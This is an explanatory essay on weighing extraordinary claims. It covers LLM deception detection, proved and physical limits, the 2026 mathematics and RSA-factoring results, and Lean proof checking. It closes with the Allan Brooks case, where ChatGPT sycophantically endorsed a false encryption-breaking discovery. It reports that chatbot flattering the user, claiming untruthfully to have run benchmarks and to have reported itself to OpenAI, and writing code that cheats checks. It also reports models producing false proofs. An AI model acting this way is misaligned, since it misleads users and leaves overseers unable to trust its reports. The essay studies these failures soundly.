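People who rely on intuition are barely better than chance at telling lies from truths, and language models that read a transcript do about as well. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave four models 700 statements, roughly half of them false. The statements came from hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court trials and interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. Each model judged every statement under seven theories of deception, once with only a summary of the theory and once with the summary and relevant passages from the theory's main publications.

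The models were right 54.6% of the time, and the extra passages made no difference. Accuracy varied little with the choice of theory, from 50.9% to 58.8%. It was highest with a theory in which the judge looks for details and complications, in line with the findings on human witnesses.

The theories had a much larger effect on how trusting the models were. When given the theory that most communication is honest, the models called 88.1% of statements truthful. This shows a strong truth bias, the tendency to judge statements honest more often than the evidence warrants. They showed the opposite bias when given the theory that honest people offer details others can verify, calling only 32.2% of statements truthful. Markowitz and Levine say that a theory gave the models a decision rule for cases where they had no real evidence. Across all conditions, a verdict of "truthful" had a likelihood ratio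 of only about 1.2. When a user asks a chatbot whether a story sounds honest, the answer may therefore depend more on the chatbot's instructions than on the story.

More capable models might improve on this, but only if the text contains signs of deception. Software trained on labelled examples averages 74.4% accuracy, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026). In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) suspect that much of this success comes from quirks in how researchers collected the examples. For their own collection, they asked people to argue for a statement and report whether they believed it, and counted an argument as deceptive if its writer didn't. Every kind of software they tried performed near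 chance on these texts, including some that did well on older collections.

The language models in that study, including the larger ones, called most arguments truthful. Asking them to reason step by step reversed this bias but did not make them reliable. Their explanations showed that they often treated factual correctness as a sign of honesty, which confuses the claim with the person making it. Someone who thinks the Earth is flat but argues that it is round is being deceptive, even though what he writes is correct. A model that judges honesty this way makes the opposite mistake to the reverse-plausibility argument, because it will trust a liar who says something ordinary and distrust an honest witness who reports something strange.

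Language models can also supply the signs of honesty on request. In the experiment by Pfründer and colleagues, people and a language model rewrote invented stories that a trained classifier had confidently recognised as false, with up to ten attempts at each. The model got 90.6% of its stories past the classifier, compared with 52.7% for the people. Experiments on coaching had already shown that people who know the CBCA criteria can raise a false account's score by adding details that meet them. Rich, untidy detail was informative partly because a liar needed some knowledge and imagination to invent it, and a chatbot can now do that for him.

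## Claims to have beaten a computational or physical limit

Users sometimes tell an assistant that they have done something experts call impossible, such as cracking a standard cipher or building an engine that needs no fuel. A chatbot can make any such story sound honest, so the story's style is a poor guide to whether it is true. But the assistant can compare the claim with a known limit, and sometimes check it directly.

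Experts call something impossible for four different reasons:

1. A theorem rules it out.
2. A physical law rules it out.
3. Most experts believe that nobody can do it, but they have no proof.
4. Nobody has done it yet, or it would cost too much with today's methods.

The prior probability that someone has beaten the limit is zero for a theorem and extremely low for a well-tested law. For a conjecture or a record, it ranges from tiny to substantial and can change within weeks. Many conjectures and records fell in 2026, so an assistant that treats every limit as equally firm will reject some true claims. It will also accept nonsense if it treats them all as equally doubtful.

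### Limits that are theorems

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could use it to write a program D that reads the code of any program and checks whether that program stops when it runs on its own code. D then runs forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When D runs on its own code, the checker's answer about D is wrong either way.

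A lossless compressor, which must allow exact recovery of the original, cannot shrink every file. There are 2^n files of n bits but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 shorter ones. If every n-bit file shrank, at least two of them would become the same shorter file, and nobody could tell which one to restore. By the same counting, fewer than one n-bit file in 500 can shrink by ten bits or more.

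Sorting by comparison has a limit of this kind too. Each comparison of two items has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k starting orders. A thousand items can start in 1000! orders (1,000 × 999 × … × 1), which is about 2^8529.4. A method that always works therefore needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case and at least 8,529 on average over all starting orders.

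If a user claims to have beaten one of these limits, the claim is false as stated. No likelihood ratio can make it probable, because a prior of zero stays at zero when multiplied. But the assistant is much more likely to have misunderstood the user than mathematicians are to have missed a mistake in such a short proof, so it should ask whether the user means a weaker claim. There is useful software that proves that many ordinary programs stop, but it must be allowed to answer "don't know" sometimes. A compressor may shrink every file its author tried, because text and pictures are full of repetition. A sorting program can use far fewer than 8,530 comparisons if the items start nearly in order, or none if it sorts them into piles by value, as a teacher might sort exam papers by mark.

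Sometimes the weaker claim depends on a loophole. In 2001 the programmer Patrick Craig took up Mike Goldman's offer of $5,000 to anyone who could compress a file of random data. Craig got permission to submit several compressed files instead of one. He split the data wherever a certain character appeared and left that character out, since the ends of the files showed where it belonged. The files were smaller in total than the original only because the rules excluded the space a computer needs to record where each file ends.

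### Limits set by physical law

Physical laws rest on experiments, so the chance that one is wrong is never zero. A law can also rule out less than people think. One example is Landauer's limit, which people often cite to show that nobody can break modern encryption.

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, this minimum is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

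A 256-bit key has about 1.2 × 10^77 possible values, and a search that tries them one by one will test about half of them on average. Even if each test erased only one bit, the search would take about 1.7 × 10^56 joules at room temperature. The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, so it would need about a trillion times the age of the universe to supply that much. Cooling the computer to 3 kelvin would reduce the energy only a hundredfold. If a user says he tried all the keys on an ordinary computer, the assistant can be as sure he is wrong as it can be about anything in physics.

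But Landauer's limit applies only to erasing bits. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle avoid erasure by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. Nobody has a practical computer of this kind, and even one that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 2 × 10^51 years. A flaw in the cipher is a more realistic threat, because it might let an attacker skip nearly all the keys, and Landauer's limit doesn't rule that out. People also recover encrypted files by guessing a weak password or finding a copy of the key. So a person who claims to have opened a file with 256-bit encryption may well be telling the truth, unless they also claim to have tried every key.

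### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011 a large team of physicists reported that neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, seemed to travel faster than light, which would break one of the best-tested laws in physics. Their experiment, OPERA, timed neutrinos over the 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva, to a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. The neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have, a difference in speed of about one part in 40,000.

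The OPERA team published the result in good faith, after months of looking for a mistake, and partly so that others could help find one. There was already evidence against it. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away reached Earth within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light. But their energies were different from those of OPERA's neutrinos, so this did not quite settle the question.

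In November the team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos and got almost the same answer. This ruled out one possible error, in how the physicists had matched arrivals to departures, but both measurements used the same clocks and cables. Early in 2012 the team found a loose fibre-optic cable that had delayed a timing signal and made the neutrinos look early. It also found a clock running at slightly the wrong rate, which had partly hidden the effect. ICARUS, another experiment in the same laboratory, timed neutrinos from the same beam and found them no faster than light, and OPERA got the same result after the team corrected its errors.

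The original result had a reported significance of about six standard deviations, so chance alone would produce it about once in a billion tries. But that calculation covered only the errors the team knew about, so it doesn't give a likelihood ratio large enough to overturn almost any prior. If one careful experiment in 1,000 contains a serious fault that nobody has noticed, the likelihood ratio can't be higher than about 1,000, however precise the measurement. With a prior of one in a million for faster-than-light neutrinos, the odds after the announcement would be only about 1 to 1,000.

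The physicists had good reason to want a believable result, but they reported an unbelievable one because that was what they measured. A user whose homemade engine appears to put out more energy than it takes in may also be reporting what he measured. It would be wrong to suspect him of lying, but his honesty doesn't mean the engine works.

### Conjectures that fell in 2026

The best-known unproved limit in computing is that P does not equal NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can *check* that quickly. Most experts believe that some problems in NP are outside P, but nobody had proved it as of the start of December 2026.

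Nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is hard. If P equals NP, factoring is easy, but a fast factoring method would not show that P equals NP. A user who claims to have such a method is therefore claiming much less than one who claims to have proved that P equals NP.

A conjectured limit can look just like a proved one. It is a theorem that sorting n items by comparing them takes at least about n log n comparisons. Computer scientists also believed for decades that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes at least about n log n steps, but this was only a conjecture. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results that its models had found, including a way to multiply in fewer steps. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives the new running time as n times log n to the power of about 0.9999999999999. An assistant that remembered only that "n log n is the limit" would have been wrong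 to reject the multiplication result, although it would have been right to reject a similar claim about sorting.

The result has no practical use, because the exponent is so close to 1 that the saving on a number with a billion billion digits is less than one part in a trillion. On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, a more dramatic result that also has no practical use. The hypothesis holds that, in the worst case, the time it takes to find true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of constraints must grow exponentially with n.

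In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the paper's own settings to calculate that its algorithm starts to do better than trying every combination at around 2^131071 variables, far more than any computer could store. So a user would be right to say that AI has refuted the hypothesis, but wrong to add that his scheduling software will now run faster.

Other proofs make limits firmer. The Unique Games Conjecture roughly states that when many constraints have to hold at once, even a poor approximate solution can be extremely hard to find. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the conjecture. The proof implies that for a large group of optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard, so a fast way of doing it would show that P equals NP. A claim to have a fast program that always beats that method is therefore far bigger than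 it would have seemed in September.

Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the Unique Games conjecture at MIT, first heard about the proof on 11 September, when a friend texted to ask whether he was close to settling the question himself. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that he thought it was a joke. More messages followed, with the rumour that OpenAI had a proof. Minzer's first reaction was reasonable, because jokes about famous problems are more common than solutions, but OpenAI did have a proof. Experts can also be wrong about the mathematics. Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, lists another result from the October release, on quantum computing, that was the opposite of what most researchers had expected.

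The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people announce proofs of it every year and almost all are wrong. If 50 people announce a proof in a year, and there is a 10% chance that one of them is right, any given announcement has about a 1 in 500 chance of being correct.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. He had a better record than most claimants, but the proof was much stronger evidence because he released it as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Within a day, other people had checked it and found it correct. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson recalls that a dinner companion asked him the evening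 before the announcement whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

### Records in factoring

RSA, one of the most widely used encryption schemes, depends on factoring being hard. An RSA user publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read messages meant for that user. The company behind RSA published a list of such products as a challenge. By 2020 the largest that anyone had factored was RSA-250, which has 250 decimal digits (829 bits).

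On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X followed by "divides RSA-260". When people asked how he had found it, he said he had used "good old paper and pencil". Hall called this explanation dubious and perhaps a joke in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, but pointed out that one division was enough to confirm the result. Readers could therefore accept that Lu had a factor without believing his account of how he got it.

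Hall was less successful at guessing the method. He supposed that Lu had not used AI and had tested primes one after another. That search would never have worked, because there are more than 10^127 primes with 130 digits. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu had help from AI agents and graphics processors (GPUs). The factor proved that he had split the number but didn't show how he had done it.

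Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 with Claude's help. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs, and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that AI agents had found cheaper ways to attack 1024-bit keys, which some old systems still use.

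None of this came close to factoring the 2048-bit keys that are now standard. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, judged them still out of reach for conventional computers. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes the year's records to faster engineering rather than new mathematics, and estimates that RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896 with the best published method. If RSA-896 took 30 GPU-years, RSA-2048 would take about a trillion GPU-years.

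An assistant can easily be out of date here. One whose training data ended in August 2026 would wrongly reject every record and proof described above unless it looked them up, though it would still be right about halting and compression.

### A claim without a certificate

By late November there was a rumour that an AI company had found a fundamentally faster way to factor large numbers. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) reports that Aaronson, citing several sources, said OpenAI or Anthropic might be able to do this in polynomial time on ordinary computers, which would threaten every RSA key in use. Others traced the rumour to six AI-generated papers from Google. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger, pointed out that those papers only proved how long the existing method takes, without the unproved assumptions that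 earlier estimates needed.

The papers' failure to support the rumour did not show that it was baseless. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, each company had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the codes that secure online traffic. The companies say these weaknesses "have always existed". Newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not have them. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods, so the statement neither confirms nor rules out a faster way to factor.

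Outsiders can't check such a statement as they could check Lu's number, so they have to judge it as testimony. Both companies benefit when people think their models are powerful, which is a reason for some doubt. But they say they reported the weaknesses to the US government and that its 2 December announcement refers to those weaknesses, which the government could deny if it were untrue. The companies also say they will move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, several years ahead of plan. If they do, that will support their claim, because a company that knew the weaknesses were invented would pay for the move and gain no security from it.

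So the statement is credible, although it claims less than the rumour did. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) interprets it as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe is imminent. But the statement does show that a widely trusted limit can be wrong for years without anyone outside a laboratory knowing. An assistant should therefore allow for the possibility of unpublished advances when it estimates how likely a claim is.

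### A user who says he factored RSA-2048 on a laptop

Suppose a user tells an assistant that he factored RSA-2048 on his laptop last night. By the estimate above, the best published method would need about a trillion GPU-years, so his claim would be true only if he had made a mathematical discovery that generations of specialists missed. Assume the prior probability of that is one in a billion. If he had done it, there might be a 10% chance that he would tell the assistant.

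Next comes the false-report rate. Perhaps he factored a small practice number and thought it was a real key, or misread his program's output. He may be joking, or testing the assistant. A chatbot may have convinced him, as one convinced a Canadian named Allan Brooks in 2025 that he had found a way to break encryption. Suppose that for all these reasons together, one person in 100,000 would make the claim falsely. Then:

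likelihood ratio = 0.1 / 0.00001 = 10,000

posterior odds = 0.000000001 × 10,000 = 0.00001

The odds are about 1 to 100,000. His message has made the claim ten thousand times more likely, but it is still almost certainly false. For even odds, the false-report rate would have to be one in ten billion, which is less than one false claimant in the world's population. If the assistant raises its prior a hundredfold because of the December statement, the odds become about 1 to 1,000, which should hardly change what it believes.

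He might argue that nobody would lie about something so easy to check. But he could be sincerely mistaken, and it is odd to argue this instead of sending the factors.

If he does send them, the assistant can check the claim without estimating anything about him. It should use a program to multiply his two numbers and compare the product, digit by digit, with the published value of RSA-2048, which has 617 digits, begins with 2519590847565789 and ends with 720357. Language models often make mistakes when they multiply long numbers without a program. If every digit matches and neither number is 1, RSA-2048 is factored, however unlikely that seemed beforehand.

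The two factors are a *checkable certificate*, which is hard to produce if the claim is false but easy to verify. There are about 10^305 primes of the right size, so the chance of guessing a factor is negligible. The remaining doubt is whether the check was done correctly, for example whether the assistant compared the product with the right number.

Readers can do part of such a check on RSA-896, because *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number and both factors. The factors end in 919 and 489, which multiply to 449,391, and RSA-896 does end in 391. This would expose a careless fake, but it is easy to choose two numbers whose last digits work, so only the full multiplication can confirm the factorization.

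A claim to have factored a large number should be tested on a number the claimant didn't choose. Anyone can have a computer multiply two large primes in about a second and then present the product as a number he has "factored". Some large numbers are also easy to factor, such as those whose two factors are very close together. RSA-2048 is a good test because the challenge's organisers published it long ago, and a claimant could not have built it from primes he already knew. The assistant should look the number up rather than copy it from the user's message, since the user could have substituted another one. Likewise, someone other than the claimant should supply the file for testing a remarkable compressor or the meter for testing a fuelless engine.

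Even correct factors would not prove that he found them on a laptop, because he might have used a data centre or copied them from someone who did. To test his method, the assistant could run a program that generates a new 2048-bit number and ask him to factor it in the time he says it takes.

If he refuses to send any factors, that counts against him. He could send them even if he thinks the method is too dangerous to reveal, since Lu published a factor without revealing his method. Suppose someone who has the factors would withhold them 10% of the time, while someone who doesn't have them always has to refuse. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and lowers the odds from 1 to 100,000 down to about 1 to a million.

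### What a Lean proof certifies

Someone who claims to have factored a number can show the factors, but a claim such as "P does not equal NP" needs a proof. A user may offer one in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a computer usually checks every step of a formal proof, down to the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this. A proof that passes is a checkable certificate, no matter who or what wrote it.

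But the kernel checks only that a proof establishes the statement in the file, and that statement may not be what the author says it is. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3, so the statement is false and a user could "disprove" Fermat's Last Theorem in one line.

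About 38 of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but someone who read only that "the paper comes with Lean code" could easily be misled. The code is still worth having. Three papers in the release turned out to have a sign error, and none of them came with Lean code.

Finding out what a formal statement means can be very hard. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions, and a mistake in any of them could change the statement's meaning.

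The Riemann hypothesis was easier, because experts had already put a careful statement of it into Mathlib, Lean's shared library. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers accepted the result. Rubinstein (2026) describes his own check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files passed, and he confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because an author can add axioms, including ones that would make any statement provable.

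Proof checkers can have bugs. The Collatz conjecture says that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof that the proof checker Lean accepted, although it was invalid. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

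The false disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) cited this as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers, and its author knew of no case of one catching an error that the kernel missed. Two days later de Moura had several such cases, because an AI system from OpenAI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel and nanoda caught all of them. He seems to be right that a second checker is worth running, provided it is up to date.

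As with human witnesses, a second checker helps only if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a newer checker, con-leche, which has been formally proved unable to accept a contradiction as long as standard set theory is consistent. That proof doesn't cover bugs in the software that turns con-leche into a running program, so its developers also wrote a version in another programming language. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof.

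AI has made such precautions more important, because in 2026 models became very good at finding bugs. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem it was given. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. If a user's Lean file appears to prove that P equals NP, a wrong statement, an extra axiom or an outdated checker is still a more likely explanation than a correct proof. A computer can test for the last two in minutes if the file is small.

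## The chatbot that endorsed Allan Brooks's false discovery

A chatbot can itself be the source of a false claim. In May 2025 ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario who had not finished high school, that he had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break encryption. The New York Times reported his story that August from a transcript he supplied. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later studied the whole conversation, which lasted about three weeks and ran to more than a million words. Brooks kept asking whether the discovery was real. Like the assistant in earlier sections, he had to judge an extraordinary claim on the word of a source he couldn't inspect.

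### From pi to breaking codes

On 6 May Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, and that night he asked ChatGPT about it. He remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. Within 36 messages, according to replies quoted in *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), ChatGPT was telling him that he had "pierced the veil" and was saying what leading thinkers had only begun to whisper. Brooks had offered only a few musings, with no definition, equation or testable prediction. Philosophers wonder why mathematics describes nature so well, and ChatGPT treated his interest in the question as progress towards an answer.

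Brooks objected that he hadn't graduated from high school. ChatGPT answered that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. That example shows that someone without schooling can do great work, but not that Brooks had done any. When Brooks asked if he sounded delusional, ChatGPT said he was "not even remotely crazy". He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, by the Times's count.

The claim grew mostly at the chatbot's suggestion. ChatGPT proposed trying the theory, which it called chronoarithmics, on the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that will fit in a bag. In ChatGPT's version, the items' weights and values could change over time, which makes it a different problem, so solving it would not be progress on the original. Brooks, who had no training in programming, ran the code ChatGPT gave him without knowing what it did. By 8 May ChatGPT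 said the work was worth patenting.

The chatbot then suggested cryptography. It started with simple puzzles and soon told Brooks he had shown that all digital security could be broken. Terence Tao, a mathematician the Times consulted, said that when a language model is asked to write code to verify something, it will often take the easiest route and cheat.

On 15 May, at ChatGPT's urging, Brooks sent warnings to the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and other bodies. He also wrote to cryptographers on LinkedIn, saying his system had broken the new standard codes designed to resist quantum computers. The chatbot had advised him to call himself an "independent cryptography researcher" on his profile so that people would take him seriously, but the title did not make his claim any more likely to be true.

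### How it explained doubt and silence

On 13 May Brooks asked whether the chatbot was stuck in a role-playing loop. It replied that he was onto something real and "so new it feels like a dream". Brooks had doubted the idea because it seemed unreal, and ChatGPT treated that as a sign of originality. This is close to the reverse-plausibility argument, although the chatbot didn't claim that nobody could have made the idea up. Both a real discovery and three weeks of flattery might feel like a dream, so the feeling didn't help Brooks tell which he was experiencing.

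It is less clear whether ChatGPT counted the experts' silence in the theory's favour. Two days after Brooks sent his warnings, only one cryptographer had replied. On 17 May ChatGPT wrote, without any evidence, that surveillance by at least one national security agency was "now probable". The message implied that somebody was taking the warnings seriously, and Brooks began checking the street for a black van. But there is no mention of the silence in the published words.

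ChatGPT did explain away Brooks's brother's doubts. When the brother said that Brooks had delusions of grandeur, ChatGPT told Brooks that "not everyone is ready to glimpse what's under the veil". Like the defenders of the Hitler diaries, it had an answer to every objection and never became less confident.

Brooks eventually interpreted the lack of replies better than the chatbot did. In late May, ChatGPT claimed to have used chronoarithmics to decode a radio signal from space, and Brooks wrote to astronomers about it. He could understand why a famous astronomer would ignore him, but none of the dozens of junior researchers he had written to had answered either. Suppose each of 30 researchers had a 10% chance of replying to a sound claim and almost no chance of replying to an unsound one. One unanswered message would lower the odds that the claim was sound by only a tenth, but 30 would divide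 those odds by about 24.

### Two questions to Gemini

Brooks had already taken his theory to Gemini, Google's chatbot. It replied that *if* chronoarithmics were viable, he would be an almost unprecedented genius. Gemini had not said whether the theory was viable, but ChatGPT agreed enthusiastically and Brooks felt reassured for a while.

On 24 May he tried again, having realised that his earlier prompts had been leading. He described the discovery to Gemini as a hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini replied that the chance it was real was near zero, and that the other AI had more likely misunderstood the problem and was mirroring its user's excitement.

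Gemini had far less information about chronoarithmics than ChatGPT did, but its answer accounted for how rare such discoveries are (the prior probability) and how often a chatbot would announce one falsely (the false-report rate). Calling ChatGPT's code-breaking "fundamentally impossible" was too strong, since no theorem rules it out and AI models did find real weaknesses in cryptography in 2026. But a probability near zero was right for a claim from a May 2025 chat with no decrypted message to show.

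For half an hour Brooks pasted each chatbot's replies into the other, until ChatGPT admitted the discovery was false. It apologised, and when he called it dangerous, it agreed. The admission was true, but it was no better as evidence than ChatGPT's earlier endorsement, because ChatGPT was again agreeing with what Brooks believed at the time.

### Checks it ran and checks it only described

ChatGPT produced code that Brooks could run. It also told him that they had tested their discoveries against real benchmarks, but Gemini told him this was false. Each claim could have been properly tested. A program for the knapsack problem can be compared with existing ones on published examples, and a method of breaking codes can be tried on a message that someone else has encrypted. The one cryptographer who replied to Brooks had offered him such a test by sending him puzzles to crack.

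ChatGPT's clearest false report came at the end, when Brooks demanded that it report itself to OpenAI. It said that it had, and that people would review the conversation. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, describes how Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found these statements in the transcript. Adler knew of no way for ChatGPT to report itself, but the chatbot was so insistent that he asked the company whether it had added one, and it had not. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI himself, but Adler thought most of the replies missed the point, giving advice on matters such as personalisation settings.

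Adler ran OpenAI's safety classifiers, programs that label a chatbot's behaviour, on a stretch of more than 200 messages. Milton reports that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks unwaveringly in 86% of its messages and flattered him as unique in 91%. As a rough estimate, if ChatGPT endorses a worthless theory 86% of the time and a sound one at most 100% of the time, the likelihood ratio of an endorsement is at most 1 / 0.86, or about 1.16. Fifty independent endorsements of that strength would multiply the odds by about 1,900, raising a one-in-a-million claim to about one chance in 500. But the endorsements Brooks received all came from one model in one long conversation, so together they provided little more evidence than the first.

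### How training and long conversations produce sycophancy

Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It can arise from the way companies train chatbots:

1. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices.
3. The company adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well with the reward model.

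Human ratings can train a chatbot to agree with users when raters can't tell which answer is right. Suppose raters choose between pairs of answers, one that wrongly agrees with the user and one that corrects him. They notice the error in 80% of pairs about cooking but only 10% of pairs about new mathematics, and otherwise choose the answer that agrees. They therefore prefer the agreeing answer in 20% of the cooking pairs and 90% of the mathematics pairs. A chatbot trained on these ratings learns to correct users about cooking but agree with their mathematical theories. Real raters are less uniform, but Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that human feedback and reward models favour some persuasive but untruthful answers.

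In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model Brooks used, and users complained that it flattered them with every reply. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI admitting that it had no specific tests for sycophancy before the release. But OpenAI withdrew the update about a week before Brooks asked about pi, so the update can't be the whole explanation for the chatbot's endorsement of his discovery.

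A long conversation makes the problem worse because a language model writes each reply as a continuation of everything before it. After a hundred replies that praise a theory, more praise is a much more natural continuation than a retraction. A new feature also let ChatGPT draw on Brooks's earlier chats, so it could repeat his hopes back to him, such as his feeling that he was destined for something greater.

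In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) tested a small part of this. They edited conversations so that a model appeared to have proposed a false theorem itself, then asked it to prove the theorem. The two strongest models were largely unaffected, but the weaker ones attempted false proofs up to 15.6 percentage points more often than when the theorem came from the user. These conversations had only three turns, so they are weak evidence about one that lasts three weeks.

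Sycophancy can mislead even a careful reasoner. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who applies Bayes's rule to what a chatbot tells him. The chatbot chooses which of two pieces of evidence to report. The more sycophantic the chatbot was, the more often the user became confident of something false. A chatbot that invented evidence could also cause this false confidence without being sycophantic, but sycophancy made the problem worse.

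A small example shows how true statements can do this. Suppose each piece of evidence about a false theory has a 40% chance of favouring it, and that favourable evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5 while unfavourable evidence divides them by 1.5. An impartial chatbot would report favourable evidence 40% of the time, and the user would soon give up the theory. A sycophantic one looks at two pieces and reports a favourable one if there is one, so it reports favourable evidence 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). After 100 reports, the user will typically have heard 64 in favour and 36 against. If he started at even odds and took the reports at face value, he would put the odds at about 85,000 to 1 in favour of a false theory.

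### The lawsuit and OpenAI's changes

Brooks sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 6 November 2025. His case was one of the Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025), which two legal organisations filed in California that day. He alleges that the company designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic", and he wants damages, warning labels and independent audits.

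On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated Brooks's case with eleven others and paused them all until a new judge could take over (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI had supported the move. The order is procedural and doesn't address whether ChatGPT harmed anyone. The same lawyers have kept filing suits, and Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more against OpenAI in October.

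OpenAI called Brooks's experience heartbreaking and told Fortune that it involved an earlier version of ChatGPT. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which it designed to be less sycophantic. It also says work with more than 170 mental health experts cut improper responses to users in distress by 65 to 80%. That would not necessarily have helped Brooks at the start, when he was excited about an idea and not in distress.

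### Asking models to prove false theorems

A better measure of the problem is how often models claim to prove false statements. Petrov and colleagues had a model alter problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into plausible but false statements. A former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist reviewed the results, which left 501 problems. The researchers then asked eleven models to prove them. GPT-5 did best, producing a false proof 28.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

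Models were usually more likely to accept a false statement when they could not solve the original problem. On problems that called for a proof, GPT-5 accepted 20.8% of the false statements when it could solve the original and 47.2% when it could not. This is bad for someone in Brooks's position, because a user with a revolutionary theory is asking about things the model can't work out.

The wording of the request mattered, as it had with Gemini. When Petrov and colleagues asked one of the weaker models to prove the opposite of each false statement, it tried 97.7% of the time. Telling models to check a statement before proving it also helped, lowering DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by 34.4 percentage points.

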